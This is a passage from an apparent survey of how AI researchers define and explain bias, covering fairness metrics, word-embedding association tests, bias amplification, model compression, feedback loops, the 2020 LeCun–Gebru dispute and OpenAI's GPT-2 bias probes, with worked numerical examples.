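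The same thing happens with common tests of fairness. One requires equal approval rates for each group, another requires equal error rates, and a third requires a given score to predict outcomes equally well in each group. All three are symmetries, and in many cases no system can satisfy them all. Waters and Honenberger recommend choosing a test according to the system's use, with equal approval rates for emergency payments to citizens, equal error rates for loans and pre-trial release, and equal predictive value for advertising, where errors do little damage. These suggestions are sensible, but they depend on views about which errors matter, and someone could dispute those views while accepting everything Kelly wrote about symmetry.

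So the definition mostly moves disputes to the choice of standard, just as Danks and London's did. It still helps, because anyone who alleges bias has to name the things that should have been treated alike. Waters and Honenberger also put the questions in a useful order. Given records in which Black Americans reoffend more often than white Americans, they would first ask whether the sample is skewed and then whether the records are wrong. They would conclude that the difference is real only if the sample and the records are both sound, and would then ask whether it is fair and how to stop a model from perpetuating it.

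Their approach also addresses Edenberg and Wood's worry that a neutral definition would let a company dismiss complaints by saying that every system is biased. The company would still have to defend the particular bias that people complained about.

### Two formulas

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, took a narrower approach. They reviewed 415 papers on neural networks and concluded that researchers used "bias" for two different problems. A model has Type I bias if it performs unevenly across groups, and Type II bias if its predictions depend on the group. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the correct answer, A for the group and d for a measure of performance, such as accuracy. Then:

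Type I bias: the largest value of |d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) − d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)| is above zero

Type II bias: the largest value of |P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| is above zero

Here a and a′ are any two groups, and "| A = a" means "among members of group a". For Type I, Li and colleagues take the largest gap across all pairs of groups and all possible measures of performance. Only Type I requires knowing the correct answers. The names may cause confusion because statisticians already use "type I error" and "type II error" for false positives and false negatives.

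Each formula corresponds to well-known tests of fairness. Demographic parity is the absence of Type II bias. Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive) and the same false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that it labels positive). A model that fails equalized odds has Type I bias, but one that passes may still have Type I bias by some other measure.

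### A loan example

The earlier hiring example, with 60 suitable men and 40 suitable women, showed that a perfect model can fail demographic parity. The same numbers can show what happens if a bank insists on parity in its lending. Of 100 applicants from the north of a city, 60 would repay a loan, as would 40 of 100 from the south. A bank using a perfect predictor would approve exactly those people. To achieve parity, it could instead approve 50 from each area, giving priority to those who would repay, but it would then reject 10 northern applicants who would repay and approve 10 southern applicants who would not.

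| | Perfect predictor: north | Perfect predictor: south | Equal approvals: north | Equal approvals: south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The perfect predictor has no Type I bias but has a Type II gap of 20 percentage points. Equal approvals remove this gap but create Type I bias, because the bank turns down ten northern applicants who would repay and lends to every southern applicant who would. Accuracy is then 90% in both areas, so a bank that checked only accuracy would miss the Type I bias.

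The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Then:

approval rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If t and f are the same in both areas, as equalized odds requires, the gap in approval rates is:

(t − f) × (0.6 − 0.4)

This is zero only if t equals f, meaning the bank is as likely to approve someone who would default as someone who would repay. When repayment rates differ, a bank can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only by making decisions unrelated to repayment, such as by drawing lots.

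Even a lottery has Type I bias under Li and colleagues' definition. One of their performance measures is positive predictive value, which here is the share of approved applicants who repay. If the bank approves half of each group at random, this share will differ between the groups, at about 60% in the north and 40% in the south.

When repayment rates differ between groups, a useful model has no Type I bias only if it is perfect. If t and f are the same across groups, equal accuracy requires t + f = 1. Equal predictive value requires either f = 0 or t = 0, and a model with t = 0 approves nobody who would repay. A useful model must therefore have t = 1 and f = 0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of fairness is strict, and defend it as an ideal.

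The example also shows that the formula for Type II bias does not match its description. In the description, Type II bias is a model's reliance on a group attribute to make predictions, but the formula only measures whether predictions differ between groups. The perfect predictor's approvals would differ between north and south even if it never learned where anyone lives, because repayment differs. The equal-approvals policy has no Type II bias under the formula, even though it has to apply different standards to the two areas.

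A better test of whether a model relies on an attribute is to change that attribute and nothing else, as Gao and colleagues did with gender in their pairs of candidate profiles. (Even this can miss other information that gives the group away.)

### Confusion in 415 papers

Li and colleagues searched paper titles from four major AI conferences, up to February 2025, for "bias" or "fair", and then followed citations in both directions. They left out papers on other subjects, including inductive bias and sampling bias. They classified the rest mainly by the problem each paper addressed and the method used to test the solution.

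They counted 253 papers on Type I bias, 284 on Type II and 25 surveys. The total of 562 counts some papers twice because they deal with both types. In 246 of the Type II entries, the data included labels for the attribute that caused the bias. In eight, the researchers knew the attribute but had no labels for it, and in 30 they did not know the attribute. The attribute need not be a social group. A model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them also has Type II bias, although this harms only its accuracy.

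Li and colleagues describe five forms of confusion:

- Researchers use one term for both types. Of four papers that claimed to address "dataset bias", two dealt with Type I and two with Type II.
- They cite the wrong problem as their motive. Some papers begin with face recognition working worse for certain groups (Type I) and then try to stop predictions from depending on an attribute (Type II).
- They invent new terms for old problems. "Minority group bias" and "bias as underrepresentation" both mean Type I, while "task bias" and "sensitive attribute bias" both mean Type II.
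- They use unsuitable measures, such as testing a remedy for Type II bias by comparing true positive rates.
- Surveys of the field do not separate the types clearly. Li and colleagues say that a well-known survey, the one by Mehrabi and colleagues, hardly cites work on Type II bias that comes from misleading correlations.

Li and colleagues give examples of each confusion but not how many of the 415 papers it affects, so their claim that the problem is extensive is hard to check. The mismatch between motives and methods does resemble the one Blodgett and colleagues counted in language research.

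Part of the explanation is historical. According to Li and colleagues, concern about bias began with human decisions that depended on a protected attribute such as race or sex, and researchers later applied this idea to algorithms. Uneven performance became a second concern as neural networks spread, especially after a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that classify faces by gender.

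Research areas also differ in what they mean by bias. When a face recognition program correctly identifies a man, its answer has to depend on his sex, because the name it returns is a man's. People in that field therefore think of bias as accuracy that differs between groups, while someone who works on loans may think first of approval rates that differ between groups.

Li and colleagues also ran experiments to show that either type of bias can occur without the other. In one, they trained a simple model on artificial data in which one group supplied 1% of the examples. The model labelled a third of each group positive, so it had no Type II bias, but its accuracy was 100% for the larger group and 65% for the smaller.

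The reverse experiment was less successful. The model labelled 35.9% of one group positive and 64.6% of the other, with an accuracy of about 86% for both, and Li and colleagues concluded that it had Type II bias without Type I. But they compared only accuracy. Half of each group in the test was actually positive, so the two rates can be worked out from the published figures. For the group with 35.9%:

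t + f = 2 × 0.359 ≈ 0.72

t − f = 2 × 0.860 − 1 ≈ 0.72

The true positive rate for one group was therefore about 72% and the false positive rate about zero. For the other, the same calculation gives about 100% and 29%. The model had Type I bias by the paper's own definition.

No other result was possible with this design, because if two groups have the same share of positives, a model whose true and false positive rates are the same for both groups must label the same share of each group positive. Type II bias can occur without Type I only when the groups' shares of positives differ, as in the loan example. So Li and colleagues are right that the two problems are distinct, but this experiment doesn't show it.

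One of their real data sets, a census sample of 48,842 Americans, does contain such a difference. In it, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. A perfect predictor of high income would therefore have a Type II gap of 19.5 points, almost the same as the bank's.

When Li and colleagues cut the number of women or men in the training data, accuracy fell for that sex. When they instead strengthened the link between sex and income, the gap in predictions widened. The types of bias can therefore respond to different changes in the data, which is a practical reason to separate them. However, Type I bias remained even with balanced data, where the model's predictions were correct for 85% of the women and 78% of the men.

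In a test on photographs of celebrities, hair colour matched sex perfectly in the training data, yet accuracy was almost the same for women and men. If half of each sex were blond, a model that called every woman blond and no man blond would be right half the time for both, so comparing accuracy would not reveal that its predictions depended entirely on sex.

### What 6,520 abstracts mean by bias

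In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how AI researchers as a whole use the word "bias", so they kept the unrelated meanings that Li and colleagues had removed before starting. They searched several databases and conference sites for "bias" and found 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates and keeping only papers in English from after 2000 left 14,355, and 6,520 of these also contained one of their AI terms, such as "machine learning".

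Jarrahi and colleagues sorted the abstracts with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to appear together and represents each topic as a set of likely words and each abstract as a mixture of topics. An abstract with "image", "segmentation", "noise" and "brain", for example, probably belongs to a topic on medical scans. The program produced 39 topics. Since its results depend partly on chance, the team ran it three times and kept the 24 topics that appeared in every run. Two of the researchers then judged whether each topic was coherent and related to bias. The team dropped six topics and grouped the remaining 18 into four themes.

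| Theme | Topics | A meaning of "bias" within the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Classification, neural network parameters, predictive modelling, reinforcement learning, clustering | A constant that training adjusts |
| Application-specific | Cybersecurity, medicine, information retrieval, image segmentation, language processing, computer vision | A smooth distortion in MRI scans |
| Data | Domain adaptation, bias shift, systematic preference, distribution of training data | Annotators favouring one label over another |
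| Social and ethical | User behaviour, fairness and discrimination, ethical issues | Discrimination by race or gender |

Jarrahi and colleagues then describe two broad conceptions of bias. In the technical conception, bias is a lasting departure from accuracy that researchers can measure and reduce statistically. In the sociotechnical conception, it is unfairness that arises from technology and society together, so a better algorithm cannot fully remove it. They consider the algorithmic and application-specific themes mainly technical and the data and social themes closer to the sociotechnical conception, but warn that the division is not rigid.

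The division between technical and sociotechnical topics looks doubtful for the data theme. One of its four topics, "systematic preference", concerns search algorithms designed to favour promising solutions. Jarrahi and colleagues say that researchers who study these often aren't concerned with how people will use the algorithm. Another, "bias shift", concerns a problem that slows the training of image-recognition networks. Both seem to belong on the technical side. Language processing, by contrast, is in a mainly technical theme although much of its research is about stereotypes. Moving these three topics would change the split from 11 technical and seven sociotechnical topics to 12 and six. The bigger problem is that the themes are divided on several different principles, so a paper on unfair medical data could fit any of the last three.

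Some of the variety they found also exists only because the word "bias" has several meanings. An engineer who adjusts the bias constants in a network is not disagreeing with a lawyer about discrimination. Kelly's definition can be stretched to cover even these cases, though knowing this would not help the engineer or the lawyer do anything differently. The distortion in an MRI scan makes the same tissue look brighter in one place than another, and a constant added to a weighted sum breaks the symmetry between positive and negative inputs.

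People in the same field sometimes use "bias" for both a flaw and something useful. In cybersecurity, it can mean a shortage of examples of rare attacks, which makes a detector worse, or a parameter that engineers tune to make the detector better. In computer vision, some researchers deliberately give models the human bias towards looking at the centre of a picture, because it helps to predict what people will notice.

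Abstracts are a limited source for this kind of study because they rarely define terms and may mention bias only once in passing. A topic model also groups papers by their whole vocabulary. Papers on MRI scans form a topic because they share words like "image" and "brain", even if their authors understand bias differently. Jarrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their topics may reflect such word patterns instead of ideas of bias, and that full texts might have been more informative.

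They tried to correct for this by reading the 20 most relevant papers in each topic before writing down what bias meant there. That is at most 360 papers, or about 5.5% of the total, all chosen for being typical. The two judges also disagreed about whether six of the 24 stable topics were related to bias. The study is good evidence that researchers use the word in many ways, but weak evidence of how common each use is.

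Jarrahi and colleagues recommend that authors explain whether they see bias as an error, as discrimination or as something useful, where it comes from and whom it affects. Researchers would not have to give up their separate meanings. The recommendation is close to Blodgett and colleagues' advice from six years earlier, but extends it to the rest of AI.

### Controlled vocabularies

One could give authors a common list of terms instead of asking them to explain their own. *Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data* (Russo and Vidal, 2024) presents such a list, Doc-BiasO, which both people and computers can use. Doc-BiasO is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations between them. It has 389 classes, 316 of them from existing vocabularies for describing data, models and similar subjects. The classes include 51 kinds of bias, with definitions based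 on NIST's 2022 report.

The main example for the Doc-BiasO ontology is popularity bias, in which a recommender system promotes items that are already popular at the expense of less popular ones. The ontology connects this bias to recommender systems, to a possible harm (erasure) and to three measures, including a Gini coefficient. The coefficient is zero when every item gets the same number of links and rises as the links concentrate on fewer items. For a site with four films and 100 links, it is 0 if each film gets 25 links and 0.75 if one film gets all 100. A developer can query the ontology for a definition of popularity bias or a list of its measures, and attach the results to a description of a data set.

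This makes records easier to search and compare, but it doesn't settle what bias means. Russo and Vidal's entry for "bias" defines it both as a concentration on a particular subject and as prejudice for or against a person or group, especially when people consider it unfair. A specialist in medieval poetry is biased only under the first definition.

Software checks found no contradictions in the Doc-BiasO ontology, but such checks examine the formal relations between classes and do not interpret the definitions, which are written in ordinary English. The ontology may therefore also have inherited faults from NIST's glossary, such as the single definition for both emergent bias and concept drift.

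Russo and Vidal also considered two other ontologies that classify bias differently. One covers fairness metrics and divides bias into seven subclasses, while the other covers the risks of AI systems under European law and treats bias as a type of consequence. Doc-BiasO can refer to both, but to combine their records by computer, somebody would still have to decide when their entries for "bias" mean the same thing. Russo and Vidal say that practitioners outside research had not yet tested their ontology, and that no vocabulary could include every bias or replace human judgment about context.

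A narrower vocabulary has a better chance of producing consistent labels. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, wanted to label short Python programs written by language models. An obvious case is a function that makes every male candidate a team leader. They collected 15 types of bias from earlier research and removed those that a reader could not reliably recognise in a single piece of code. Measurement bias was one of these, because code alone does not show whether a recorded number is a good stand-in for anything. Six types remained:

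- demographic bias, or different treatment by group
- stereotype bias
- proxy bias, which uses a stand-in for a protected attribute
- threshold bias, which comes from a rigid cutoff
- representational bias, which leaves some people out of a favourable category
- naming bias, as in a function called "find_superficial_people" that selects people by ethnicity

Basha and colleagues set rules in advance to keep the labels consistent. Annotators may use "threshold" only if the code compares something with a cutoff, "proxy" only if the code does not mention a protected attribute, and "representational" only for favourable treatment that involves a protected attribute. However, the table of labels contradicts the last rule, since it includes a representational label for unprotected attributes.

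Two of the researchers practised on about 30 programs at a time, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each round. After five rounds they agreed on about 98% of the labels. Basha and colleagues warn that this figure reflects discussion and is not a formal measure of reliability. The result shows that two people who wrote the guidelines together can learn to apply them consistently, but people who weren't involved in writing them might agree less often.

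The researchers then gave the taxonomy and its rules to language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, classified about 80% of the programs correctly, and its explanations were about 80% similar to the human ones. The similarity score compares strings of characters, and part of each explanation follows a template that they had included in the model's instructions, so some of the similarity may come from copying the template.

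Even with these rules, annotators have to judge whether a selection criterion is fair. Basha and colleagues contrast the function that selects men with an unbiased one that selects candidates with a leadership score of at least 90. But one of their templates for threshold bias describes a rigid cutoff on a non-protected attribute that disadvantages people near the boundary. Read literally, this also fits the unbiased function, which rejects a candidate who scores 89. The code doesn't show whether the score is a fair basis for choosing leaders, so the annotator has to decide.

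## Explanations of where bias comes from, 2016 to 2022

A common explanation of model bias in the late 2010s was that models copy the bias in their data, or "bias in, bias out". Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan provided influential evidence for this with a test of word associations, which they released as a draft in 2016 and published in the journal *Science* in 2017. Later researchers confirmed that data matter a great deal, but they also found models that exaggerate a skew in their data, lose accuracy mainly on rare cases, or influence the data they are later trained on.

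### The word-association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) looked in word embeddings for associations that people show. Its test imitates the implicit association test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker at labelling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the reverse. The paper used ready-made embeddings from a program called GloVe, which had learned 300 numbers for each word from about 840 billion words of web text.

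One can picture each list of numbers as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a higher cosine means that two words are more closely associated. For any word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If X is a set of flowers and Y a set of insects, then:

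effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y

Suppose s is 0.2 for "rose", 0.1 for "daisy", −0.1 for "ant" and −0.2 for "flea". The flowers average 0.15, the insects average −0.15, and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so the effect size is about 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers worked out how often a random division of the same words into two equal sets would produce a larger one. Four words allow only six divisions, but the eight male and eight female names in one of the real tests allow 12,870.

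Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found every association they looked for, including these:

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with careers, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
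| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in the embedding test are words, not people. The effect size is also a poor measure of how strong an association is. If every s in the flower example were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.9. A high value means the two sets of words hardly overlap in their values of s, which can happen even when the gap between them is tiny. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

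The embeddings reflected facts as well as prejudices. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between a job's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that even an unbiased algorithm should be expected to produce bias, because it finds regularities but cannot distinguish the harmful ones from the rest.

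GloVe learned only from text, so its associations must have come from there. The test does not show how closely the program reproduced the associations in the text, because the researchers neither counted words in the text nor changed it and retrained the program. (Researchers later counted word pairs in the training data of larger models.) Their draft hints that GloVe did more than copy. It says that such programs "substantially amplify" the signal in simple counts of which words appear together, and that earlier experiments with raw counts had given much weaker results.

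When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan released a draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Narayanan wrote in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that AI trained on human language would "inevitably imbibe" its biases. The published version dropped "necessarily" from its title. Later evidence fits the more cautious wording better. Most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested on job candidates slightly favoured women, which one would not expect if the models simply copied old associations between men and careers.

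### Amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a model exaggerated a skew in its data. The researchers trained it on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new photographs of the same kind. The share of women therefore rose from about 67% to 84%. (The abstract gives the figures as 33% and 68%, which appear to be the gaps between women's and men's shares.)

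Some other activities changed even more. Men's share fell from 40% to 12% for "serving" and rose from 88% to 100% for "tuning". Across 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of five percentage points, and by 7.2 points where one sex already made up more than 70% of the people. But the model amplified the skew in only 45.75% of the activities.

A model can amplify a skew simply by trying to be right as often as possible. Suppose that half of all cooking photographs show clearly who is cooking, and that the other half are too unclear to tell. The model labels the clear ones correctly. For an unclear one, its best guess is "woman", which is right 67% of the time. If it instead guessed "woman" for 67% of the unclear photographs and "man" for the rest, it would match the data but be right less often:

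0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.56

So the more accurate strategy is to label only the men in the clear photographs as men. They make up 16.5% of the total, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues observed. Their model may have worked differently, but the example shows that amplification can occur without false data or a prejudiced programmer. It does require an initial skew, because with equal numbers of men and women neither guess would be better. Amplification therefore corrects the copying view more than it refutes it.

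Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by adjusting the model's predictions as a group to keep the ratio of men to women for each activity near the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, though, it raised men's share only from 16% to 20%, and even a perfect version would have raised it only to 33%, the share in the training data.

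### Compression and other choices in training

Engineers often compress a model so that it fits on a phone or runs faster. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least to the output, and quantization stores the weights with less precision. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined whether compression harms some groups more than others. They trained a model to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond, then trained others while gradually removing up to 99% of the weights. To separate the effects of compression from chance, they trained 30 models at each level.

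Hooker and colleagues removed 95% of the weights from a model that labelled people in photographs as blond or not blond. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly labelled men blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. Blond men were only 0.85% of the training photographs, while blond women were 14%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compressing a model this way preserves its overall performance by making it less accurate on rare cases.

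Their other figures make this conclusion less straightforward. The rates after pruning in the table below follow from the percentage increases that they report.

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are not blond labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

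After pruning, the model's total error rate rose by about 25% for both sexes, but the share of blond people it missed rose more for women. Whether pruning made the model more biased against men therefore depends on which error rate one uses. The clearest disadvantage for blond men existed before pruning, when the model missed 63% of them. Training put little pressure on the model to correct this, because missing every blond man would have lowered its overall accuracy by only about another 0.3 percentage points.

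Hooker and colleagues also looked at the photographs for which most compressed models gave a different answer from most full ones. Rare attributes were overrepresented in these photographs, and even the full models were right only about half the time. A developer can use such disagreements to find cases worth checking, even without knowing anyone's sex or age.

*Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that pruning does most damage to classes that are either underrepresented or complex, so a common class can also lose accuracy if it is hard to recognise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) shows that privacy-protecting training can disadvantage underrepresented groups. A gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones. Later experiments suggest that private training does not necessarily make a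 model less fair, especially when developers choose a model design that suits it.

Sara Hooker brought this evidence together in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). She called the impartial model a myth and argued that choices such as how long to train a model affect its accuracy on underrepresented groups. Suresh and Guttag added learning bias to their list of sources of bias the same year. Hooker also pointed out that correcting the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause trouble, and to have complete labels for those attributes and any proxies for them. Changing the training method may require less information.

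Later research on language models has confirmed that compression can alter bias, but not that it always worsens bias. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) describes the effects found so far as mixed, with overall scores sometimes hiding opposite changes for different groups. In a study by Hua and colleagues, summarised in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), quantization switched up to 21% of responses between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%. Answers a model had been unsure of were three to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

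### Feedback and selection

A model can also affect the data that it or its successor later learns from. Predictive policing programs use crime records to suggest where to send patrols, and patrols create new records. In the earlier example, two districts had equal crime, but one had 11 recorded arrests and the other had 10. The program widened that gap by always sending its only patrol to the district with 11.

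A less extreme program would not correct the mistake either. Suppose it divides patrols in proportion to recorded arrests, so that the first district gets 11/21, or about 52%. If patrols are equally likely to make arrests in both districts, about 52% of new arrests will also be in the first district. Its expected share of all arrests stays at about 52% however long the program runs. Collecting more of this data makes the false difference look better established.

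The police could avoid this by comparing arrests per day of patrolling. A district with 110 arrests from 110 days would then look the same as one with 100 arrests from 100 days. But if the program never sends patrols to a district, there is no arrest rate to compare, so the police would have to send some patrols there to measure it.

This differs from copying because the original gap of one arrest could have been chance. A feedback loop can turn a chance difference into a lasting disadvantage even if no officer is prejudiced. The arithmetic does not show how much of any real city's crime map arose this way, which is hard to establish because nobody has a full record of undetected crimes. Similar loops can affect programs that choose what people see. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* proposes to measure them by how far the model's boundary between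 relevant and irrelevant items shifts from one round to the next, and by the size of its "blind spot", the items that users are unlikely to see.

Selection can even reverse a bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses an economic model of discrimination to show that a program trained on the choices of biased people need not inherit their bias. For example, managers might hire white applicants with an ability of at least 3 out of 5, but Black applicants only if they score at least 4. If every score is equally common in both groups, the white employees will average 4 and the Black employees 4.5. A program trained on employees' performance, without a direct measure of ability, will then favour Black applicants.

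The reversal depends on what the company records. If the same managers rated performance and took half a point off every Black employee's rating, both groups would average 4 and the advantage would disappear. If the program learned to predict who was hired instead of who did well, it would probably repeat the managers' discrimination. "Bias in, bias out" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies how the bias got into the data and what the program is supposed to predict.

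### The 2020 dispute over data

These questions became the subject of a public argument in June 2020, after PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces, turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program made everyone look white because most of the faces in its training pictures were white, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

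Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied to Yann LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, LeCun answered that he had never said data was the only cause. He listed five causes of social bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system. But he thought data had become the main one, because newer models learned for themselves which features of an image to consider, whereas engineers used to choose them by hand.

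LeCun was largely right that PULSE's bias came from its training data. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that an analysis of part of that data found far more white men and women than Black women. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that when PULSE's makers trained it on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. This is good evidence that the data were a major cause, though 10% to 21% of the results were still wrong.

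His critics had a good case about bias in general. Yoav Goldberg, another AI researcher, pointed out that systems had often amplified small biases in data, as Zhao's model did. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of loss function also matters. He suggested that minimising the average squared error on pictures of the whole American population would make almost everyone look white, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black.

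The choice of loss matters, but in the simplest case it has the opposite effect. Suppose that 70% of the faces that could match a blurred picture have light skin, recorded as 1, and 30% have dark skin, recorded as 0. The guess with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.7, which is a mixture of the two. The guess with the lowest absolute error is the median, 1, which leaves out the minority entirely.

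The dispute was partly about whether a given change counts as a change to the data or to the algorithm. LeCun recommended showing a model each category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was also an algorithmic choice, and either description seems reasonable. The cooking example has the same ambiguity, since either balancing the photographs or changing how the model guesses could prevent amplification. Kareem Carr, a statistician, called the argument "dumb" because both kinds of change were solutions.

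Stinson later pointed out that better data could not have solved the problem with Toronto's alphabetical online classes, because the surnames were already correct. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. Finding the problem in a data set does not show whether the people who collected or chose the data were careless.

This distinction may explain some of the anger. Critics worried that blaming data would excuse the people who design systems, and several also found LeCun condescending for explaining the subject at length to an expert and then asking for a "non-emotional" discussion. His defenders thought he had argued politely and people had misread him. On the technical question the two sides were closer than they sounded, because LeCun accepted causes other than data and his critics did not deny that data could cause bias. They disagreed about how much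 each cause mattered, and a single example could not settle that. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) takes the more promising approach of treating biased data and biased programmers as rival theories that are both likely to be partly true, and describes a field experiment to test them.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-2

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that biases reflect both the training data and researchers' choices. GPT-2 was an early language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. They tested the two largest versions with probes, which are inputs meant to reveal what a model tends to produce, and sorted the continuations.

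- After "The criminal", the models mostly wrote about men.
- After "The victim", men appeared slightly more often than women. Male victims more often suffered shootings, beatings and stabbings, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic abuse.
- The models most often described a criminal suspect as "white" or "black".
- They strongly associated "God" with Christianity.
- When they received a sentence in Bangla about eating two bananas, they mostly answered in English or with meaningless characters.

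Solaiman and colleagues suggested an explanation for each result. They pointed out, for example, that men made up 73% of Americans arrested in 2017 and that Christianity is the dominant religion in English-speaking countries. The influence of researchers' choices was clearest for language, since the training data excluded documents that were less than half English.

These explanations are plausible, but the probes did not test them. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the results "could reflect" crime statistics or news reports, but they did not count how often criminals in GPT-2's training text were men, or train another version of the model on different text. It is also unclear what an unbiased result would have been. If 73% of continuations had been about men, the model would have matched the arrest figures, but some readers might still have objected to the stereotype.

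The two versions showed no statistically significant differences in bias on gender, race or religion, which fits the explanation that these biases come from their shared training data. But the larger version produced Bangla and related languages more often, although much of its Bangla was still nonsense. A model's size can therefore change a bias even when the training data is the same.

In a footnote, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that there were no standard methods for analysing bias, "no established ways a model can be biased", and no unbiased researchers. The second claim was true in the sense that researchers had not agreed on a list of types of bias, but it is too strong if taken literally, because Friedman and Nissenbaum had published such a list in 1996. The lack of standard methods was a more immediate obstacle to finding the causes of bias.

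### Why causes were hard to study

To show that something causes bias, a researcher has to change it and see whether the bias changes. This requires a measure that responds to the bias itself. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported that tests of a model's internal associations, such as the word embedding test, often failed to predict how models behaved in use.

A program built on embeddings can have different biases from the embeddings themselves, partly because it does more than look up associations. A CV filter, for example, also learns from past decisions about applicants. It may learn to ignore a link between women and family in the embeddings, or learn from those decisions to reject women even if the embeddings contain no such link.

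Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be invited to interview than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues later tested the same names and described their test as a replication, treating a name's closeness to pleasant words as the equivalent of an invitation. But their test involved no employers, job applications or hiring programs.

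Tests of what a model writes can be unreliable too. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, ask whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a similar one without the stereotype. The items were often flawed. If one sentence contains a grammatical mistake, for instance, a model may prefer the other for that reason alone. Suppose that 30% of the pairs have this flaw and a model chooses the stereotyped sentence in 80% of them, but in only 50% of the sound pairs. Its overall score is:

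0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

This score looks like a moderate bias, but the model shows no preference on the valid pairs. If a new training method made the model less sensitive to grammar, the score would fall towards 50%, and the developers might mistakenly conclude that the method had reduced stereotyping.

Without a valid measure of bias, it is unclear what a claim about the cause of bias refers to. Suppose developers remove some text from the training data. The effect size for the association between gender and careers falls from 1.5 to 0.5, but the CV filter still accepts men ten percentage points more often than equally qualified women. The text helped cause the association, but removing it did not reduce the gap in acceptance rates.

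Even valid measures of bias may disagree, because they measure different things. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but made models' output less toxic. Whether quantization appears to cause bias can therefore depend on the test.

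## Tracing bias through training runs, 2022 to 2026

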